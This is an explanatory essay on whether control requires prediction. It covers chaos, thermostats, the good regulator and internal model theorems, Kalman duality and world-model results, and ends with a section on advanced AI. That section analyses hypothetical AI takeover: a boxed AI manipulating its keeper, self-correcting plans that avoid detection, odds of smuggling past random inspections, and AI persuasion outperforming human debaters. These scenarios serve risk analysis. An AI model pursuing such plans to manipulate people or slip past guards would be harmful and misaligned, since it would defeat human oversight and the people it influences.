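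Suppose someone outside a room can flip a lamp's switch but cannot see the lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off. Flipping the switch doesn't change those chances, so ΔH_open is zero. Looking into the room provides one bit of information, which is enough to make sure the lamp is off. An informant who is right 90% of the time provides only 0.53 bits. Acting on the informant's word leaves the lamp off 90% of the time, with 0.47 bits of uncertainty remaining, and no other use of the same information does better.

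If the room also had an "off" button, the person could remove the whole bit of uncertainty without looking. The reset sequence of nine button presses works the same way. It removes two bits of uncertainty about a four-state machine without any measurement, because one of the buttons merges two states into one. The bound therefore allows control without information, but only through actions that merge different states.

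In a chaotic system, small adjustments usually can't do this. Each bounce in pinball adds 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so ΔH_open is −2.32 for a player who can only shift the ball. To keep uncertainty from growing, the player needs at least 2.32 bits from each measurement, which matches the data-rate theorem. Touchette and Lloyd apply the bound to the logistic map under the 1990 method of chaos control. They conclude that each measurement must provide at least as many bits as the smallest Lyapunov exponent the controller can select, in bits per step. In their simulations, the method needed more than this minimum.

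Low entropy is necessary for precise control but not sufficient. A lamp that is certain to be on has zero entropy, but that doesn't help someone who wants it off. The bound covers only a single action, although *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions similar results for repeated feedback. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) builds on these ideas to choose how a controller should act at a wall to reduce drag in a turbulent flow.

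### Too little force

An agent can know exactly what will happen and still be too weak to change it. Suppose the strongest possible nudge moves the pinball's arrival point by 20 mm, and nothing else disturbs the ball. An error of 4 mm would grow to 20 mm by the next disk, which a full nudge cancels. An error of 6 mm would grow to 30 mm, which a full nudge reduces to 10 mm. That 10 mm would grow to 50 mm by the following disk, and another full nudge would leave the ball 30 mm off, so it would miss. If the error starts above 5 mm, the player will eventually lose the ball, even with perfect foresight.

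Foresight can still help before the system reaches the tipping point. Suppose a single kick is about to shift the ball 30 mm to the right. If the player learns of it in time for only one nudge, the ball will be 10 mm off afterwards, which is too far to recover. With one more bounce of warning, the player can first move the ball 4 mm to the left. This offset grows to 20 mm by the time of the kick, so the second nudge only has to cancel the remaining 10 mm.

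Such tricks rely on errors growing. A boat that can move at 3 km/h through the water cannot hold its position against a steady current of 4 km/h. With a forecast, the crew could start further upstream, but if the current continues, the boat will eventually drift past the position it was meant to hold.

Stein stresses that no controller of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system from every starting state. A limit on how quickly the controller can change its push has the same effect. In his simulation of the X-29, small commands gave orderly responses. Once the commands were large enough that the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, a very small further increase made the aircraft diverge.

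In February 1989, a prototype of Sweden's unstable Gripen fighter crashed while landing. The cause was an oscillation that developed when its control surfaces reached their limits. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons. The next redesign fixed the problem.

Stein's other example is the Chernobyl reactor, which was unstable at low power because more steam strengthened the nuclear reaction, and a stronger reaction produced more steam. He estimates that power doubled roughly every 0.4 seconds in the final surge, about as fast as a three-metre broomstick falls, which is slow enough for a person to balance it by hand. But the operators had withdrawn nearly all the control rods and disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When the power began to rise, the controller inserted its three available banks of rods at full speed, but they were too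 few and too slow to stop it.

Stein calls this his own simplified reading of the accident, which he first gave in a 1989 lecture. In 1992, an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency put more weight on the design of the control rods. Their graphite sections could briefly strengthen the reaction as the rods entered the core, so the emergency shutdown may at first have increased the reactor's power.

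## Whether a good controller must contain a predictive model

Even perfect prediction doesn't let an agent control an event if the agent lacks the force to change it. Babylonian astronomers knew that eclipses recur in a cycle of about 18 years, and modern astronomers can predict them to within seconds. But delaying an eclipse ten years from now by one minute would take, by a rough estimate, the combined push of several hundred million Saturn V rockets.

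A thermostat seems to control a room's temperature without a predictive model. It turns the heating on when the room cools to 20°C and off when it warms to 21°C. It works all winter without a weather forecast or any way to detect whether the sun is shining through the window.

But the thermostat's rule works only because heaters warm rooms. If an electrician connected the same thermostat to an air conditioner, it would turn on the cooling when the room got cold and never turn it off. The wiring therefore reflects a prediction that the heater will warm the room. If that prediction is the electrician's and not the thermostat's, the thermostat controls the room without predicting anything.

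### Who knows that heaters heat

The computer scientist Richard Kennaway argues in *Without models* (2009) that a controller need not contain a model of the system it controls, even if its designer had to know something about that system. He says a controller contains a model if signals inside it are designed to relate to each other as the corresponding things outside do. Some controllers meet this definition, such as those that run a small simulation of the process they control. A thermostat does not. Its designer had to know that the heating should come on when the room is too cold, but the thermostat itself contains only a rule for working a switch.

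One of Kennaway's exercises shows how little information the thermostat uses. Suppose it is 10°C outside and someone places a candle so that it keeps the thermostat 5°C warmer than the rest of the room. The thermostat will still stay between 20 and 21°C, but the room will stay between 15 and 16°C. The thermostat controls its own temperature, so it controls the room's only as long as the two match.

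Some readers thought Kennaway's definition was too narrow. One proposed that a controller has a model whenever it shares information with its surroundings, so that someone who examined the controller would learn something about those surroundings. By that standard a thermostat has a model, because it registers the temperature. Kennaway replied that a thermometer also registers the temperature but controls nothing.

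Another reader argued that the rule itself contains a prediction. Suppose a cruise control accelerates a car by 0.5 km/h per second for every km/h that it is below the set speed. If the driver raises the setting by 1 km/h every second, the car ends up a constant 2 km/h below it. This lag disappears when the setting is constant, so the reader concluded that the rule implicitly predicts no change in the setting, on average. Kennaway had already rejected this kind of claim in the article, arguing that such an implicit prediction is no different from no prediction.

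This dispute is partly about the meaning of "model". In the sense that matters for planning, a world model lets someone work out what would happen if the agent acted differently. Nobody could work out by examining a thermostat how warm the room would get if the heating stayed on for an hour, so Kennaway is right that it contains no model in this sense.

Several readers answered that the thermostat would not exist without the designer's model. Kennaway agrees, but points out that the finished device works because of what the designer put into it, regardless of how the designer chose it. So controlling the room's temperature does depend on a prediction, but it is a very general prediction about heaters, and the designer made it only once.

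Sometimes a controller works even though nobody predicted which way its actions would move the system. Evolution produced the knee-jerk reflex by keeping the variants that worked, so no designer had to work out which way it should move the leg. In 1983, the mathematician Roger Nussbaum described a controller that can stabilise a simple unstable system without anyone knowing in advance which way its pushes act. It pushes one way and then the other, more strongly each time, until the error dies away, though the error may become very large first.

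### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to have proved that a good regulator must make a model of the system it regulates. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), other works have cited their paper more than 1,700 times.

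Their proof is short. Suppose the water supply to a shower is equally likely to be too cold, right or too hot. A regulator detects which and can add hot water, do nothing or add cold water. Conant and Ashby call the regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which here means making the temperature at the shower head as predictable as possible. They assume that the probabilities of the system's states are fixed, and they describe a regulator by the probability of each response in each state.

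Suppose the regulator adds hot water half the time when the supply is already right, but otherwise responds perfectly. The shower is right five times in six and too hot once in six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. The regulator could lower the entropy by more often choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. The same is true of any regulator that mixes responses with different outcomes in one state, so an optimal regulator never does this. It may mix responses that lead to the same outcome, but that serves no purpose, so the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response for each state.

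Conant and Ashby call this rule, a function from the system's states to the regulator's responses, a model of the system. This is much weaker than what most people mean by "model". In their abstract they describe an isomorphism, which would be a one-to-one match, but the theorem allows the function to give many states the same response. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it may even assign the same action to every state. A regulator that always does the same thing, regardless of the system's state, would then count as a model of the system.

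Low entropy doesn't guarantee the right outcome, so a shower that always scalds people would count as perfectly regulated by this measure. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be optimal without being a model.

Conant and Ashby's paper "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" was mainly about regulators that detect the cause of a disturbance before it has an effect. Their example is a cow in an icy wind. Its skin senses the cold, and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. They considered a thermostat's method primitive and inferior because it responds only after an error occurs, so some error always remains.

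### Wentworth's repair

John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He objects to its weak notion of a model, and also to its proof, which gives the regulator direct access to the system's state, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. A reader's comment there quotes the mathematical physicist John Baez, who got stuck on the original paper and guessed at what its theorem should be.

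Wentworth looks for conditions under which a regulator must contain a real model. In his version, the regulator must make the best possible decisions. It receives information in at least two stages, and must remember what it needs from the first while storing as little as possible. The later information determines which of many different tasks it must do.

Suppose an agent watches ten tosses of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias initially equally likely. Someone will then offer it a bet on the next toss, at odds it doesn't yet know. The agent can forget the order of the tosses, but it must remember the number of heads. After six heads the chance of another is 7/12, or about 58%, and after seven it is 8/12, or about 67%. If a bet on heads is worth taking only when the chance is above 60%, the agent should take it after seven heads but not after six. The agent therefore needs to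 distinguish the 11 possible numbers of heads, but not all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses.

Wentworth proves that, under his conditions, what the agent stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities it should assign to the system's states, given what it has seen. In the coin example, those probabilities give a forecast of the next toss. But if the agent knew that the bet would be at even odds, it would only need to remember which side came up more often. The agent has to keep a model because it could face various tasks. A thermostat has one task and acts on its latest reading, so the repaired theorem doesn't apply to it.

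### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

The internal model principle, a control engineering theorem that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976, does apply to ordinary feedback. Under this principle, a controller that completely cancels a persistent disturbance, and keeps doing so if the system's properties change slightly, must contain something that can generate that kind of disturbance.

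This is because an error of zero gives the controller no further information, but the controller still has to push against the disturbance, so it must produce the right pattern of pushes itself. Integral action does this for a constant disturbance, such as the tilt of the pinball table, because the running total keeps supplying the same push.

A different disturbance needs a different generator. Suppose the table rocks, shifting the ball 4 mm left at one bounce and 4 mm right at the next. A player who fully corrects each measured miss will keep missing by 4 mm. If the player adds integral action, with k = ½ as before, the misses settle at about 5.3 mm, because the running total responds to a shift that has already reversed.

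The player can instead keep a number m that changes sign at every bounce:

u(t) = −a x(t) − m(t), with m(t+1) = −[m(t) + ½ x(t+1)].

If m starts at zero, the misses are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 mm, on alternating sides, and keep shrinking towards zero. The player needs to know that the table rocks back and forth once every two bounces, but can learn from the misses how far it rocks.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that both this principle and the good regulator theorem define an internal model so loosely that the definition covers systems that don't use one. He concludes that neither is evidence that an agent needs a model of the world to act optimally. A running total is a very simple model, since it is one number that stays the same, like the tilt it cancels. But it is not trivial, because the wrong generator makes control worse on the rocking table.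 These generators predict what the disturbance will do next, but not the effects of the agent's own actions.

The principle also applies only to exact cancellation. A player who can tolerate misses of 4 mm needs no generator. Random knocks have no pattern for a generator to reproduce, so a controller that detects them only through their effects can never cancel them exactly.

### Kalman's duality

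In 1960, the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed that estimating a system and controlling it lead to the same equation. In the earlier system whose errors double at every step, the best push without forecasts was −1.62 times the error, and the average penalty was 4.24 per step.

Now take an observer who can't push this system and sees it only through an instrument with a noise variance of 1. The observer forecasts each state before reading the instrument. The best method corrects the next forecast by 1.62 times the difference between the reading and the last forecast, and its average squared error is 4.24. Both problems come down to solving

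P = 1 + 4P/(1 + P).

In the control problem, P is how much a present error will cost in the future. In the estimation problem, it is how uncertain the observer remains because of past noise. The parts of the two problems correspond:

| Estimation | Control |
|---|---|
| noise in the readings | cost of pushing |
| size of the disturbances | cost of being off target |
| what the instruments measure | where the pushes act |
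| works forwards from the first reading | works backwards from the end of the task |

In his reply to Heninger, Gwern called prediction and control duals. This is correct for linear systems with squared penalties, but it doesn't make the two equally hard in a given system. If the instrument's noise variance is 0.01 and pushes are penalized 100 times as heavily as before, the forecasting error is 1.04 while the control penalty is 301. The duality pairs estimating one system with controlling another, in which motors replace the first system's instruments. Astronomers, for example, have excellent instruments and no motors. The dual of their problem is that of an agent with powerful motors and no instruments, so solving it wouldn't help anyone stop an eclipse.

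An agent that has to push the system and also has noisy readings should combine the two methods. It keeps a running forecast of the state, corrects it with each reading, and pushes −1.62 times the forecast. This controller plainly contains a predictive model, because it works out each forecast from the growth factor of 2 and the expected effect of its own push. But an engineer can multiply everything out and get

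next forecast = −1.24 × present forecast + 1.62 × reading.

The factor of 2 no longer appears. Someone who found this rule in a machine would see a few fixed numbers and might well conclude that it contained no model, as Kennaway does about the cruise control.

### Models that are right only where it matters

Researchers who build learning agents also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and several other things, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

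In 2020, Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed a precise standard for what a model may leave out. Let v(s) be how much a state s is worth to an agent, r the reward for the next step, s′ the state that follows and γ a discount factor. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if, for every policy and every function v that the agent will use, it gives the same average as the real environment for

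r + γ v(s′).

Suppose a pinball leaves the bumpers by one of six exits, with probabilities of 5, 20, 10, 15, 20 and 30%. The first two lead to the gap between the flippers, where the ball is lost, and the other four lead back to a flipper. A model that gives 12.5% to each of the first two and 18.75% to each of the others gets every exit's probability wrong. But it gives the correct 25% chance of losing the ball, so a player who plans with it will choose the same shots as one who knows the true probabilities.

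If the machine then starts to award a bonus at the last exit, the model underestimates the chance of earning it by more than a third. Grimm and colleagues prove that fewer models qualify as the set of policies and value functions grows, and that only the true model qualifies when the set includes all of them. An agent concerned with only a few of these can therefore plan well with a model that predicts most things badly. MuZero, one of the programs tested on Video Pinball, learns roughly this kind of model. Its designers trained it to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves, but not what would appear on the screen.

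### What a versatile agent's choices reveal

Richens and colleagues prove a result about agents that pursue a wide range of goals, including agents not designed to contain a model. They consider an environment that the agent can observe fully, with a finite number of states that can all be reached from one another. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They define a world model as an approximation of these probabilities.

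The agent must be able to pursue many goals. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between several such sequences. The regret condition is that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

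√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For example, suppose an observer wants to know how likely a certain pinball shot is to hit a ramp. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can press the left flipper first and then hit the ramp at most r times in 20 tries at the shot, or press the right flipper first and then hit the ramp more than r times in 20 tries. The agent takes the same 20 shots either way, so its only decision is which flipper to press first.

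If the true chance of a hit is 70%, the agent has a 61% chance of hitting the ramp more than 13 times and a 42% chance of hitting it more than 14 times. A perfect agent therefore presses the right flipper when r is 13 and the left when r is 14. The observer infers from this switch that the chance of a hit is about 14 in 20. An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

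If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the choices of an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 steps reveal that probability to within about 7 percentage points. With goals of up to 10,001 steps, even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals it to within about 2 points. For a rare event with a 0.1% chance, the first agent's choices reveal the probability only to within about half a percentage point, so the agent may be badly wrong about how rare the event is.

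Agents that pursue only immediate results do not need to contain a predictive model. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect. Roughly speaking, the agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the regret condition. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This error fell at about the rate the theorem gives as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

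*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below ½. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two flippers would achieve at least half of the best success rate, yet its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that for agents that don't randomise, estimates from these simpler goals improve faster as the goals get longer.

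He also extends the result to agents that can't fully see their environment. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals refer to the real states, so the agent may achieve one without realising it. The best policy is mostly to move at random, and the agent's only real decision is to choose the likelier alternative at the start. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the world. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly.

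These caveats suggest that the goals in the proof work as tests of whether an agent knows the probabilities. An agent that can pass them all must know the probabilities, but few real controllers face such tests. A pinball player wants as many hits as possible, and never has to choose between aiming for at most 14 and aiming for more than 14. However, the proof needs only a small set of such goals, and the experiments suggest that the conclusion doesn't depend on perfect performance. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

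Even for the most versatile agents, the theorem requires much less than predicting trajectories. If the ball leaves the bumpers by one of six exits with fixed probabilities, the model needs only those six probabilities to represent the bumpers. The ball's path among the bumpers can still be as unpredictable as Heninger calculated.

### The two extreme positions

The forum commenter who tied control to prediction also insisted that the controlling agent must itself do the predicting. The thermostat is a counterexample, because it controls the room's temperature while only its designer can predict what heaters do. The commenter could treat the designer and the thermostat as a single agent, but the principle would then no longer be about what a controller knows. Evolved reflexes are harder to explain away, because nobody predicted how they would work.

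Prediction and control are related, so the reviewer who saw no relation between them is also wrong. One relation is the internal model principle, by which a controller that relies on errors alone can fully cancel only disturbances that follow a pattern. Richens and colleagues establish another, at least for agents that can pursue many long goals. The reviewer is right that some things, such as eclipses, are easy to predict and impossible to control, but this shows only that the two difficulties can differ. In the doubling system, a noisier instrument makes both forecasting and control worse.

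The commenter's principle is closer to true for agents with more varied tasks. A device with one task can follow a fixed rule. A device that must exactly cancel a recurring disturbance needs a component that can generate the same disturbance, and an agent that may have to pursue almost any long-term goal needs to know the probabilities of outcomes throughout its environment. But even that agent only needs probabilities, so the principle is false if it requires forecasting which path the system will take.

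### Predictable because controlled

A forecast of the temperature in an unheated living room at noon on a day next January depends on the weather and could easily be wrong by 5°C. If the room has heating with a working thermostat, anyone who knows the setting can forecast 20 or 21°C a year in advance. That forecast is good because the thermostat controls the room's temperature, which it does without using the forecast.

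In this case the outcome is predictable because an agent controls it. Conant and Ashby define a regulator's success by how predictable it makes the outcome. So the claim that nobody can control what they cannot predict is nearly always true of outcomes, but it sets no limit on what an agent can do. A forecaster has to know whether some agent can control an outcome before judging whether it is predictable. For example, nobody could predict how long a pinball game will last from the physics of the ball alone, because that also depends on the player.

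When heating keeps a house at about 20.5°C, its fuel use varies unpredictably with the weather. At 10°C outside, the heating has to make up a difference of about 10.5°C. At freezing point the difference is about 20.5°C, so the heating must run nearly twice as long. Someone who saw only the meter readings could work out roughly how cold it had been. This illustrates the sound part of the good regulator theorem, which is that a regulator's actions have to vary with whatever it is regulating against.

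Such a forecast also depends entirely on the controller. If the boiler breaks down, or it is hotter outside than the thermostat's setting, the room's temperature becomes as hard to predict as it would be without heating.

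## What the argument implies about the powers of advanced AI

Heninger and Aysja Johnson studied chaos to learn how far an AI could outperform people. They define "superintelligence" as a system with unlimited thinking power that is still bound by the laws of physics. They argue that in some domains such a system would have little headroom, which is the gap between human skill and the best possible skill, because even the best possible skill is low. People who worry about superintelligence often assume that it would have a lot of headroom.

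### Low ceilings

AI Impacts illustrates this with three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an AI can't do better. Chess left much more room for improvement, and programs have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan a shot that bounces more than a few times, so an AI could beat people only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table. Allowing for the second method is a large concession, because expert players already get high scores that way.

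The clearest example of what Heninger and Johnson argue against is a story they know only by word of mouth. In this story, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events too complicated for people to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such plans ridiculous because the chain will at some point pass through a chaotic system whose behaviour no intelligence could have predicted.

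They are more careful about the general argument. Most systems that people care about have too many variables for anyone to prove that they are chaotic. Engineers can sometimes remove the chaos, make it irrelevant, or choose which chaotic pattern occurs. Where the statistics of the motion stay predictable, a superintelligence might work them out better than people can. Heninger also does not think that low ceilings on AI's abilities make it safe. In AI Impacts' *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at perhaps 3% and supports slowing AI development.

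### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) looks for chaos in people. Uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds in one network of guinea pig neurons, and every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in recordings of epileptic seizures. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise.

Heninger and Johnson infer that where a brain is chaotic, even the best physically possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. That figure is rough, since an error of one part in a million needs about 20 doublings to reach full size. This would take 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate and at most 0.2 seconds at the neurons' rate, both short compared with a conversation.

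Heninger and Johnson conclude that people may be harder to manipulate than some fear. A superintelligence might try to simulate a person, test thousands of messages on the simulation and send the one that worked best. Chaos could make this impossible. The best forecasts of a person might then be rules of thumb, as with long-range weather. Heninger and Johnson suggest checking how well the most effective human brainwashing has worked, but they had not done this themselves.

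But they also call the strong claim that nobody can predict human behaviour "clearly false", and write that unpredictable people "might still be controllable". A controller would have to correct errors before they grew too large, using signals that could offset whatever uncertainty the chaos amplified. If that uncertainty came from individual atoms inside the brain, no outsider could supply those signals.

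This is a good argument that an agent can't control everything a brain does. But a persuader usually wants much less, such as a vote or a signature. A persuader who hears a doubt can answer it without knowing which neurons produced it, just as a tokamak's controller can ignore the turbulence in the plasma. So chaos among neurons is weak evidence about how hard it is to change someone's mind on one issue.

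### Whether intelligence matters less for long-term plans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman reached a related conclusion in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They consider the fear that an AI with long-term goals of its own could overpower humanity, and point out that people would have AI tools too, including ones built only for short-term tasks. They imagine a competition between a firm run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

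Barak and Edelman expect the AI chief executive to have little advantage, if any. The further ahead anyone predicts, the less sophisticated analysis gains over a simple rule of thumb, until the two do equally well. They therefore expect AI to be most useful for work that someone can judge when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a piece of software.

For evidence, they use the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests, taken from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The table gives each group's average in standard deviations above the norm:

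| Occupation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman conclude that jobs that involve long-range decisions require less of this kind of ability. They argue that if leadership depended mainly on it, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

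The chief executives' scores in the table don't fit the argument well, because they rise with the size of the firm, and Barak and Edelman count decisions that involve more people as longer-range.

AI Impacts thinks the argument is partly right but wrong in its details. Finding good rules of thumb for a chaotic system can take great skill, so the best possible performance does not necessarily require less skill, but each extra bit of intelligence brings less benefit. If firms also have to trade intelligence against other qualities, such as charisma, the Swedish scores would look much the same.

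A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose the heads of large firms are three standard deviations above average at running firms, and that this ability is the sum of 12 independent and equally important traits, one of which is intelligence. Their mean intelligence would then be only 3/√12, or about 0.87, standard deviations above average, which is close to the Swedish figure. An AI with average scores on the other 11 traits but an intelligence ten standard deviations above average would be almost as good at the job as they are. The model assumes that each extra step in intelligence helps as much as the last, which Barak and Edelman would deny. The Swedish data can't be used to test this assumption at that level because they include nobody nearly that intelligent.

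Barak and Edelman also argue that AI will be hard to train for long tasks. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a learner will reach the end of a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, so it will rarely be rewarded. The effect was much milder in the digit-labelling experiments described earlier, but the task there had no dead ends. Trainers can avoid much of the problem when they can restart a task from the middle. Barak and Edelman acknowledge this for chess, but doubt that it works in the real world.

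AI Impacts considers it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. Many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

### Outdoing people, not physics

A common reply to arguments from chaos is that they would also rule out much of what people have already done. If chaos is everywhere and planning requires prediction, people shouldn't be able to achieve much, yet they have travelled to the Moon and live through winters in Antarctica. Someone who argues that chaos limits AI but not people has to claim that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world. That claim is hard to reconcile with the expectation that science and technology will keep improving.

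This reply is effective against anyone who thinks that chaos rules out superintelligence. It is less effective against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some skills have low ceilings. They would still have to show that an AI would need those skills to gain power over people.

In a contest, an AI also needs only to outdo its opponents. Suppose two firms trade wheat using weather forecasts whose errors double every day. If one firm's measurements are 1,000 times as precise as its rival's, it can forecast only about ten days further ahead. That is a small gain for so much more precision, but the firm can trade on forecasts for those ten days while its rival has to guess.

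A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* objected that the essay merges the question of what no intelligence could do with that of how far AI could surpass people. The commenter imagined an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times human speed. It could not forecast next month's weather, but it would still have an enormous advantage over humanity.

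Unpredictability can help the weaker side, though. If guards search a random tenth of all shipments, a superintelligence that can't influence which ones they pick would have only a 12% chance of getting all 20 of its illicit shipments past them. This works even if the smuggler is smarter than the guards, as long as it can't avoid the search or hide the goods during one.

### Exact chains and self-correcting plans

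The plan in the story of the boxed AI has to work without any further action by the AI. Suppose the plan has 20 steps, and at each step the AI has a 50% chance of correctly predicting how someone will react. The plan would then work about once in a million tries. Better forecasts would help, but chaos limits how accurate they can get.

If the AI can see the result of each step and try again after a failure, it will need about 40 attempts on average and will almost certainly finish. The commenters on the essay suggested that a sensible AI would look for plans like this, which do not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

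Such a plan has different weaknesses. The AI must be able to observe the results, keep acting and recover from its failures. If each failure carries a 5% chance that someone notices and permanently stops the AI, its chance of completing all 20 steps falls to about 38%. If the box in the story really kept the AI from seeing what happened and acting again, it would protect people more than the chaos outside it would.

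### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on AI's influence over people. Its four preregistered experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, compared several leading AI models with human persuaders. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

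The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings, compared with a chat about something non-political:

| Persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
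| Survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. The last row compares them only with AI in the same experiment, where AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching.

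In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a non-political chat. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence helps much with social manipulation, which they compared to talking a dog out of a bone. These results count against that view, at least for text conversations with adults. But they don't suggest that AI won by predicting people better. An AI reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated closely with how persuasive each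 group was, whether or not the claims were accurate.

So AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed and volume, which chaos in the brain does not limit. Heninger and Johnson may still be right that nobody can find the perfect message by simulating a person, but AI did not need to do that to beat the debaters.

### Steering one person for a long time

These are average effects. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. A campaign can rely on such percentages without knowing who will switch, as a casino relies on its edge. Someone who needed to win over one particular opponent would have had roughly even odds of success from a single conversation with an AI.

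In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

If the average effect of persuasion fades, people could be drifting back to their old opinions. Their opinions could also be wandering unpredictably, so that the original push no longer makes a difference on average, like a small push to a speck in the baker's map. Researchers would need to track individuals over time to tell which is happening. A persuader could keep repeating the same push if people drift back, but would have to keep checking and correcting if their opinions wander. Either way, the persuader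 would have to stay in contact. One commenter on the forum found it mildly reassuring that time away from an AI, such as a nature retreat, might therefore be enough to clear its influence.

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, and the existing data are consistent with very different answers. If the effect fades by a steady 17% a month, which roughly fits the follow-up, and each monthly conversation adds another 12.9 points, the total shift would build up to about 74 points. That would be enough to turn most opponents into firm supporters. If each new conversation only restores the original effect, the shift will never exceed 12.9 points. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two, but nobody has measured it.

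The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers about subjects in which they had little at stake. Getting someone to act against their own interests for months might be much harder. But a persuader with months to work could learn what a particular person responds to, which these short conversations hardly allowed.

### From unpredictable AI to uncontrollable AI

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies the link between prediction and control to human control of AI. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. He reasons that anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as smart.

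This proof applies only to someone who tries to work out every decision unaided. A person may still predict a particular decision, or run a copy of the program to see what it does. Yampolskiy accepts that people can often predict the outcome of a system's actions without knowing the steps it will take, but he concludes that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that people can't fully control a superintelligence. One of his arguments, which relies on Conant and Ashby's theorem, is that successful control requires a model of the system and people can't model a superintelligence. But the theorem uses "model" in a much weaker sense, which doesn't require forecasting the system's actions. For example, a bank can require two signatures for large payments without predicting what any employee will do.

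*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that an agent can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. The owner of a newspaper may have no say over individual articles but can still replace the editor.

Yampolskiy's inference works only if people can't predict outcomes, no matter which safeguards they choose. His proof about individual actions doesn't establish this.

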